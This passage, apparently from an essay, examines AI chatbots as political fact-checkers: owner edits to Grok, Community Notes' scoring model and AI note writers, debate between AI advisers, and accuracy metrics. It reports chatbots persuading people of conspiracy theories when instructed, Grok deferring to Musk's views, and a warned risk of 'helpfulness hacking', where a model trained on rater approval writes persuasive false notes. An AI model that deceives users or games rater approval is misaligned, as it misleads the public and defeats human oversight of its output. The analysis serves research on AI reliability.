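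Grok could also defer to Musk without being told to. In July 2025, xAI admitted that when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none of its own and searched for what Musk or the company had said. The software developer Simon Willison found that xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis". xAI conceded that following Musk was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

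Grok is the best-documented case partly because Musk discusses his complaints in public. Other companies make similar choices. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested several chatbots on conspiracy theories and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave stock refusals to 36 questions, which suggested that Google had designed it to avoid political topics. That model is now old, but its refusals show that an owner can also influence a dispute by keeping its system silent.

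Governments can apply pressure as well. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an executive order in which the Trump administration sought to limit federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Those requirements are reasonable on paper, but the government applying them has its own positions on what is neutral.

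### How far a misleading chatbot can move people

An owner's control over the answers would matter less if people could tell when a chatbot was misleading them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again.

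In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models from four companies, with permission to invent evidence. The average changes in belief, in points, were as follows:

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
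|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The earlier evidence that AI corrections work is also, in a sense, evidence of the danger, because the same kind of conversation can move people towards a false belief about as far as it moves them away from one. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version promoted a conspiracy theory just as readily.

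People didn't seem to notice that they were being misled. In the first experiment, those who talked to the chatbot promoting the theory rated its arguments as stronger and said they had learned more from it. Their trust in AI also rose more than the other group's. Across all four experiments, people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while their politics made no reliable difference. An AI system with a reputation as a fair arbiter would therefore be an especially effective way to mislead people.

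Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the harm by roughly two-thirds and left it about as good at debunking. When it was arguing for a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. But when it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded some people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

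OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly refused to mislead. When the researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in the theories fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that resists an instruction to deceive. That protects the public from a dishonest customer who deploys the model, but much less from the company that trains it.

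The damage a misleading chatbot does also has limits. In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People were also much less willing to post in support of a theory that a chatbot had promoted than to post against one it had debunked. All participants began unsure, so the results may not hold for people with firm views. However, the researchers gave everyone the correction immediately, whereas someone whose usual chatbot misleads them would first need a reason to consult another.

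### Opening the system to inspection

The owner of an AI system can add one sentence to its system prompt and change the answers that millions of people get that day. Supporters of AI arbitration can reply that human arbiters have owners too, and that the head of CBS could fire a correspondent over his coverage of the Freedom Riders. But a proprietor who wants a newspaper to change its line has to get it past editors and reporters, who can argue, resign or tell a rival paper.

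A better reply is that companies could publish the instructions. IT-Online reported that after the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised to post Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where people could comment on every change. This would have made the July instruction about media bias easy to spot. But when xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts that month, it blamed a prompt containing the words "You tell it like it is". Willison searched the history of published prompts for that text, and it wasn't there.

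Publishing the prompt also reveals nothing about training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 rarely took a position when first asked about abortion. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often, and the content of its answers also changed. An outsider can measure that change but can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

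Researchers are also developing ways to detect ideological bias from outside. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes one such method and, in an experiment on system prompts, uses the prompt xAI deployed for Grok 4 as its neutral baseline. This is a sensible way to test whether a later prompt has shifted the answers, but it can't establish that the original answers were fair.

Andrew Hall's design for prediction markets gets closer to solving the problem, because it locks in the model and the prompt before a dispute arises. The model's owner can't change the instructions after an unwelcome verdict, as Musk promised to do. The disputants would still have to accept whatever slant the model had when they chose it. Two traders might do that willingly, but two political parties seem unlikely to agree on a version of Grok.

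### Rival national and partisan systems

If the sides can't agree on one AI system, each may adopt its own. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) argues that governments increasingly see control over fact-checking as part of "epistemic sovereignty", the authority to decide what counts as knowledge within a political community. Many states already want their own AI models, partly for security and to depend less on American companies. Asmolov worries that these models will become the official means of checking facts, leaving each country with its own version of events.

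Russia adopted the language of fact-checking before it had capable chatbots. Its state-backed "War on Fakes" project endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. Russian chatbots such as GigaChat and YandexGPT now heavily censor questions about the war, and China's DeepSeek avoids sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Asmolov also cites a finding that American models gave distorted answers to political questions in Chinese, so the problem isn't confined to models from authoritarian states.

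Some of Asmolov's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS has said that a state-sponsored fact-checking network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent because nobody has independently shown that the system works. He also suggests that Russian and Chinese models protect each other's governments. Yet the headline of the Meduza investigation he cites calls DeepSeek "fairly straightforward about the war in Ukraine". So a Russian user may be able to learn from a Chinese chatbot what a Russian one won't discuss. Foreign systems can be a useful check as long as people can reach them, but the Russian government has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

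Something milder could happen within a single country. People who use Grok for fact-checking already lean Republican, while those who use Perplexity lean Democratic. Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as the chatbot with the least liberal bias. xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Grokipedia and Wikipedia describe an abortion law that Ohio Governor Mike DeWine signed in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces DeWine as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its framing can reach people who never use Grok.

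An arbiter can settle a dispute only if both sides trust it, because the losing side has to accept the verdict. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat disagree about a crime statistic, and Grok's answer supports the Republican. If the Democrat thinks Musk tuned Grok to favour Republicans, the answer gives her no new reason to change her mind. She can ask a chatbot she prefers, and if its answer supports her, the two will still disagree, and each will be a little more confident than before.

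A partisan system can settle the argument when its answer goes against its own side. If Grok's answer favors the Democrat, the Republican has a good reason to believe it, and the Democrat won't object. Grok's original answer about political violence may have been an example, which is why Musk's promise to fix it is so damaging. Once users know that the owner changes answers he dislikes, the remaining answers are much less convincing.

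Even a single system can give opposing sides different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that after a conversation about abortion, Grok's answers on gun control reflected the political identity the user had expressed. No other system in the audit did this. Gun control is a policy question, so the result doesn't show that Grok tailors facts, but two people in a dispute would have good reason to insist on asking their question together in a new conversation.

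The best evidence against Asmolov's forecast is that AI models tend to agree unless someone makes them differ. The New York Times found that a business version of Grok that ran without xAI's editorial instructions gave fairly neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This supports Matthews's view that chatbots pull people towards a shared picture of reality, but it also shows how easily an owner can undo that effect with such instructions.

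Asmolov proposes that AI systems stop acting as arbiters in political conflicts. They would instead separate verifiable facts from contested interpretations and from the assumptions behind each side's account, perhaps by simulating a debate between recognisable viewpoints. He says that this approach is largely untested and that it shouldn't treat all claims as equally valid.

That last condition is difficult to meet. *Just Asking Questions* found that the old Grok-2 Mini gave both sides when asked about 9/11 conspiracy theories, and that its "Fun Mode" did this more consistently across the questions. Asmolov wants to avoid this false balance, but that requires someone to decide which claims count as verified facts. In a war, the two sides would dispute those decisions as hard as they now dispute verdicts. His approach would probably help people understand a dispute, but it still relies on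 an arbiter to settle the facts.

### The limits of better training data

More and better training data would make AI systems more accurate about neglected languages, places and groups, but it would do little about these objections. A complete record of political violence would give more reliable counts of deaths and incidents, but it wouldn't settle which count answers the question. Li and colleagues add that even with every correct answer in its training data, a model might fail to retrieve the right one or might combine true statements into a misleading whole.

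Filling gaps in the training data also would not stop an owner from changing the verdicts. Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o either to promote a conspiracy theory or to debunk it, and its training data was the same in both cases. More training data on a subject may even help a model mislead people, since it would have more true facts to choose from.

National AI systems are the one case where training data is clearly part of the problem, because a model trained on censored text may repeat the official account. But the government created that gap in coverage deliberately, so it would be filled only if the government wanted that. If the government improved the model only on other subjects, people would have more reason to trust the model on the subjects the government still censors.

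## The case for AI inside a human-run procedure

Supporters and opponents of AI arbiters mostly assume that the AI system would make the final decision. A third group would have AI systems do the research and draft an answer, then leave the decision to people or a published rule. The American Arbitration Association already works roughly this way in construction cases. The largest example is Community Notes on X, where AI systems now write about half of the notes the public sees and human volunteers rate all of them.

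Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for X, state the position most fully in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. In their design, both people and AI systems submit notes to a single pool, and only people rate the notes. They argue that readers' trust in a note depends much more on who approved it than on who drafted it. AI systems can quickly gather widely available information, while people are better at handling breaking news and niche subjects and at judging how readers will understand a post.

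The procedure also addresses the objection that owners can slant their AI systems. Musk can rewrite Grok's instructions overnight, but a slanted draft would still need good ratings from people who dislike the slant.

### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

Under a simple vote, whichever camp supplies the most raters wins. Twitter had this problem with its first rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described its replacement, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. (Birdwatch was the original name of Community Notes.)

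The model tries to predict every rating that every rater gives, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is how readily raters call notes helpful on average, $i_u$ is the leniency of rater *u*, and $i_n$ is the helpfulness of note *n*. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The model uses only past ratings to place each rater ($f_u$) and each note ($f_n$) on a single scale. On X, this scale turns out to follow political lines, with the left negative and the right positive. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of $f_u$ and $f_n$ is positive and the model predicts a better rating.

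X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and it meets some other conditions. In the 2022 version, a score of −0.08 or lower marked a note as unhelpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

Suppose the general average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and they form two camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1. Two notes receive 100 ratings each:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
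| Ratings from the −1 camp | 90, all helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| Ratings from the +1 camp | 10, none helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for one camp and 0 for the other. A viewpoint of −0.5 adds 0.5 for the first camp and subtracts 0.5 for the second, which leaves only 0.2 for the note itself (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0). Both camps give Note B an average of 0.8, so viewpoint adds nothing to the prediction and the note itself gets 0.5 (0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8). The old 84% rule would have shown Note A and hidden Note B.

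The example leaves out a penalty that pulls all of these estimates towards zero. The penalty is five times heavier on helpfulness than on viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's support, the model assigns more of that support to viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. On that calculation, Note B would need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40, even if 80% of both camps had approved of it from the start.

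Wojcik and colleagues tested the model on Twitter users who were not contributors. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22%. But the researchers used that survey to pick the algorithm, so it probably overstates the new method's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, which used a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

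The formula measures something close to the acceptance by both sides that an arbiter needs. But the raters are usually not parties to the dispute, and they judge whether a note is helpful. A high score is direct evidence that they agree, but only indirect evidence that the note is true.

### AI-written notes on X

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the entry rules their team at X set. An AI writer must first submit 50 test notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, at least 98% must pass an automated check for abuse, and another model checks whether they address the post's claims without giving opinions. X then limits each writer's output according to its record. A writer with a net success rate of 10% can submit 50 notes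 a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since the launch.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these writers for three months from November 2025. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about posts that enough users had flagged as misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. It declined to write notes for about 36% of the posts, mostly because they did not seem misleading and sometimes because the evidence was too thin. The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 42,521 raters submitted 108,169 ratings across the two groups of notes.

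The AI writer did worse than human writers by X's own measure, since X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

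Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings and found that politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning raters. They then recalculated the helpfulness scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

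When someone rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Raters therefore judged this AI writer to be at least as good as the volunteers, though any advantage was small.

Raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often than the human notes, and called them argumentative less often. Their main complaint about the AI notes was that they were unnecessary, a reason given in 36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes, and the AI writer sometimes corrected jokes as if they were serious claims.

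The test did not independently check whether the notes were true. Critical raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but that is only their opinion. The AI writer had its largest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and little or none on AI-generated content, which it lacked the tools to detect. Its results may therefore poorly predict how it would perform on subjects that few sources cover.

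A broader comparison looks better for AI. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, examined all 24 active AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes. However, the two groups wrote about different posts. People could write about any post, while AI writers worked from posts that other users had already questioned, so the comparison is weaker evidence of writing quality than Li and Bakker's.

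Human raters catch some AI errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that they had blocked an AI note that assumed Donald Trump was no longer president. They also never approved an AI note claiming that MSNBC's new video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of the Boston note spread. Senator Ted Cruz posted a since-deleted tweet based on it. A procedure that leaves the decision to people also has to prevent unapproved drafts from being mistaken for approved ones.

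X has since tried giving people a larger part in the writing. In its Collaborative Notes, an AI system drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the system rewrites it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Suggestions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

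### Two AI advisers on opposite sides

A rater may miss the flaws in a polished draft. One proposal is to have a second AI system argue against the one that wrote it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. Each judge gave a verdict before and after consulting the AI.

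In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They had three rounds and a set of reference sources, and the judge could question both copies. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, about 10 points below the result with debate. About three-quarters of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after hearing one adviser. Skeptical judges also did better with debate, 69.0% against 64.3%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

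Debate's gain over a single adviser depends heavily on how often that adviser is wrong. Real chatbots are right more than half the time on most factual questions. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth, well above the figure for debate, and in about 37% when it argued for the falsehood. By a rough estimate from these figures, a more reliable adviser would overtake debate once it was right about 70% of the time, if people reacted to it in the same way.

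Debate therefore reduces accuracy somewhat when the AI is reliable and protects people when it isn't, so it is most attractive on subjects where nobody knows how reliable the AI is. It may work less well on those subjects than it did in the study, though, because the researchers gave both debaters relevant sources. If no good source exists, two AI systems can argue for three rounds without either producing the fact that would settle the matter.

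In a second part of the study, Rahman and colleagues gave the judge's role to AI systems that imitated people with various beliefs. These AI judges were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Anyone who wants to reserve the decision for people therefore needs a reason other than accuracy, such as whether the losing side would accept the result.

### Evidence beside the verdict

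A simpler way to help people judge an AI verdict is to show them the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a figure for the AI's certainty, and two evidence passages that participants could open on the same page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

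People said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of them opened both passages for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Having the evidence one click away rather than on another site therefore seems to matter a great deal, although these participants were also paid to evaluate claims.

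The kind of explanation made no measurable difference to how often people followed the AI. They accepted 73.4% of its correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They accepted those errors even though everyone had access to the evidence, and the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. Of the people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less, so the readers most likely to accept a bad verdict may be the least likely to check it.

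### Sources, accuracy reports, audits and appeals

Warren and colleagues hid where the evidence came from, and participants complained. Some tried to guess the source and took statistics as a sign that it was respectable. A human-run procedure should therefore require an AI system to name its sources and show the passages it relied on. This is easy to enforce. All the AI notes in R Street's data contained a link, whereas fewer than a third of Grok's replies to verification requests named or linked to a source. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, so someone has to read the page.

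The procedure should also report accuracy separately for each group and language, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose an AI system gives 900 verdicts in English, of which 95% are correct, and 100 in Tamil, of which 60% are correct. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, even though two in five of its Tamil verdicts are wrong. The procedure would also need to report abstentions, or the system could improve its Tamil score by declining difficult questions.

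The studies of AI-written notes do not include these figures. Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues all measure success mainly by rater approval. Measuring accuracy in Tamil would require paying people who know the language and the region to establish the ground truth independently of the AI system and the usual raters.

Outsiders should be able to check the results. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them, and most of what researchers know about AI-written notes comes from this published material. Audits also have to be repeated as the models change, as they were for face analysis products. But R Street found that many AI writers had unknown operators and used unknown models, so an auditor can find a slant in an account's notes without learning who is responsible.

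R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* opposes laws that would force companies to disclose how their models work. It argues that such laws would expose trade secrets and help people game the systems, and that users will abandon a biased model anyway. The last claim is plausible for political bias, which users notice and share, but much less so for errors about a small group, since most users will never see them and those who do may not recognise them. Publishing a model's accuracy for each group would reveal very little about how it works.

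Finally, people need a way to appeal. On Facebook, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*, users are notified when a note appears on their post but cannot remove it. On X, a note's status can change as ratings come in, but it locks two weeks after someone writes the note. More ratings do little to help a person who objects that the raters didn't know the subject. A proper appeal would go to someone who took no part in the first decision and could consider new evidence, such as a page from an unscanned parish register. If the appeal succeeded, the correction should reach the people who saw the original verdict.

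### Delay, manipulation and shared gaps

The most obvious objection is that people are slow. According to Laprevotte, notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the people who will see the post have already seen it. AI writers cannot do much to shorten the delay, because their notes wait for the same raters. In R Street's data, the median time from writing a note to a decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. Most notes never got a decision, and most of the posts that users ask Grok to verify never get a note.

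A better rule for when to show notes could help somewhat. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule showed 35,945 that X had not, and raters judged these about as helpful as the ones only X's rule had shown. When both rules showed a note, the new rule showed it a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Meta has adopted X's approach, and Laprevotte reports that Meta showed only 6% of proposed notes and judged the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

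Manipulation is easiest when a note has few ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that won approval about three hours after someone proposed it. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its approved status. Requiring agreement across camps makes it hard for one camp to get a bad note approved, but it also gives a determined camp a way to block a good one.

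The company that owns the platform may also regain some of the influence the procedure was meant to remove. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer, which uses Grok models, produced 52% of the notes shown. X has published the writer's code, and its notes go through the same rating as everyone else's, but raters can only choose among the notes submitted. On 42% of the posts with an approved note, AI systems had written all the proposed notes, so X's decisions about which posts its writer examines greatly affect what gets corrected.

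X trained one of the models behind its note writer on what raters had previously found helpful. Li, De and colleagues warn that a model trained to please raters may learn to write persuasive but false notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". The scoring formula cannot screen out a false note that appeals to both camps.

It also cannot catch an error that both camps already believe. If 80% of the raters on the left and 80% on the right find a false note about the customs of a small religious community plausible, the note gets the same score as Note B and appears under the post. Members of the community would know better, but only a handful of them may be raters. They also don't form one end of the left-right scale, so the formula doesn't require their agreement. If the AI writer learned from text by people with the same misconception, the human raters are a weak check on it.

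These communities may also get less attention. X's AI writer filters out many posts seen by too few people for a note to attract the ten or so ratings it needs. The system behind Collaborative Notes rejects any draft that isn't in English. Volunteers also participate unevenly. Indicator found that people who write notes in Japanese are far more likely than the global average to have them rated helpful. A language with few speakers on X may lack both an AI system that writes notes in it and enough raters to approve them.

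## How accurate AI verdicts are, and by what standard

In the largest study of AI fact-checking on X, Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of the posts that users had asked Grok and Perplexity about. Neither bot agreed with the fact-checkers very often.

The figures have changed between versions of the study. Renault and colleagues announced the first set in February 2026, and Wack and Warren report the latest, from September:

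| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Grok was 9.5 points behind the human standard in February, a statistically significant gap, and 1.4 points behind in September. Grok's higher score accounts for 3.4 points of that change, and the other 4.7 come from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often on the larger set of posts. With samples this small, chance alone can move these percentages by several points.

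The two Grok figures may also describe different systems. The February version reports separate scores for the replies Grok's bot posted on X and for Grok models queried directly through xAI's developer interface. The directly queried models did better, and did not differ significantly from the human standard. Wack and Warren give the September figure for "Grok-3", which could mean the bot or a directly queried model. The safest reading is that Grok in 2025 agreed with a fact-checker slightly less often than a second fact-checker would have.

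Perplexity's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time in the February version. Perplexity and Grok gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they had both rated. On 13.6% of those posts, or about one in seven, one bot said true and the other said false.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which system had written the check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's checks but not to Perplexity's.

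Although Grok's and Perplexity's users split along party lines, people from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as did professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters in earlier research.

### What 60% agreement can mean

A supporter of AI arbiters could argue that replacing one fact-checker with Grok would hardly change the verdicts. An opponent could reply that fact-checkers disagree with each other on two posts in five, so neither they nor Grok are very reliable arbiters. Both are right about the numbers, but the numbers measure agreement, so we can learn little from them about how often Grok is correct.

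Suppose there are three possible answers (true, false and mixed) and every post has a right one. Each fact-checker finds it with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the two wrong answers at random. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

which comes to 59.3% when *p* is about 75%. In this case, even a system that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time. Grok's 57.9% would mean that it was right on about 73% of posts.

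Now suppose instead that 39% of the posts are so clear that every fact-checker gives the same answer. The other 61% have no right answer because the evidence doesn't favour any of the three options, so each fact-checker picks one at random. They again agree 59.3% of the time (39% plus a third of 61%). But Grok's 57.9% would now mean it was right on about 96% of the clear posts.

The published percentages could mean that Grok gets more than a quarter of disputes wrong, or that it almost never errs when a question has an answer. Scoring Grok separately on the posts where all three fact-checkers agreed would help show which is true.

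Agreement with fact-checkers can also make a system look more accurate than it is. A chatbot that finds a fact-checker's article and repeats its verdict will agree with that fact-checker even when the verdict is wrong.

### How the number of possible answers affects the score

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It gave the lowest rating to a claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". An AI system that called the claim "False" would be right in any ordinary sense, but its answer would count as an error on the six-point scale.

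The rating scale can change how accurate the same system looks. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when the researchers reduced them to true and false. On the full scale, it matched between 10% and 47%, depending on the label.

Part of the difference comes from luck. If all labels are equally common, guessing produces 50% agreement with two labels but only 17% with six. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

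$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Agreement of 60% gives a kappa of 0.20 with two equally common labels and 0.52 with six. So 60% is a poor result on a true-or-false test but a fairly respectable one on PolitiFact's six-label scale.

Even what Grok is recorded as saying depends on how coders label its replies. The two coders who sorted them for Wack and Warren agreed with a kappa of 0.76 across all four categories. Kappa rose to 0.97 when hedged replies were left out and only those that both coders had marked as plainly true or plainly false were counted. A company could raise its chatbot's published score in the same way, by counting only the questions that the chatbot answered definitely.

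### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 language models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or reply that they didn't have enough information. Some relied only on their training, while others could also search the web or spend longer reasoning.

The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for each rating combines how often the model was right when it used that rating and what share of the claims deserving that rating it identified. Macro F1 averages the six ratings' scores equally, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common rating.

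Without search or supplied evidence, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.50. Google's search models did worse than their standard versions and hardly ever cited a source.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that language models did best when researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised the top score from 0.27 to 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it.

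The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The search tool placed the matching summary among the first three results 96% of the time, so a model was usually given the correct rating and only had to recognise which summary matched the claim. That skill is useful when an old rumour returns, but it shows little about how a model would weigh evidence on a claim that nobody has checked. Removing the verdicts from the summaries and leaving the evidence would have tested that ability better.

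All 15 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also date from 2024 or early 2025, so scores of 0.1 to 0.3 don't show what a chatbot can do in late 2026. GPT-5.1 did far better in the July 2026 experiment with politically slanted chatbots, though it had an easier set of labels and could look up fact-checkers' articles.

The test also found a problem that newer models won't necessarily solve. Nearly 99% of the sources cited by OpenAI's search models were credible according to NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, but the sources leaned left overall, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. A conservative who loses a dispute could accept that each source is reliable and still object to how the sources were selected.

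### Fake pictures and misplaced videos

More recently, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that it had recorded 39 major errors in five months from Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini, some of which Google has since replaced. Full Fact chose material that was already misleading people, so the count can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary questions.

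Most of the mistakes concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

Full Fact repeated some of its questions after publishing articles about the claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that the market fire was AI-generated, and Grok still accepted the human chain. In the PolitiFact test, the researchers gave the models the right article, but Full Fact's retests show that a chatbot may fail to find or use such an article even when it's freely available.

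Chatbots also disagree about the same picture. In September 2026, people asked them about an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence. Copilot's answer would not have settled whether the photograph was real, but it was better than Grok's.

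### The "No Kings" video

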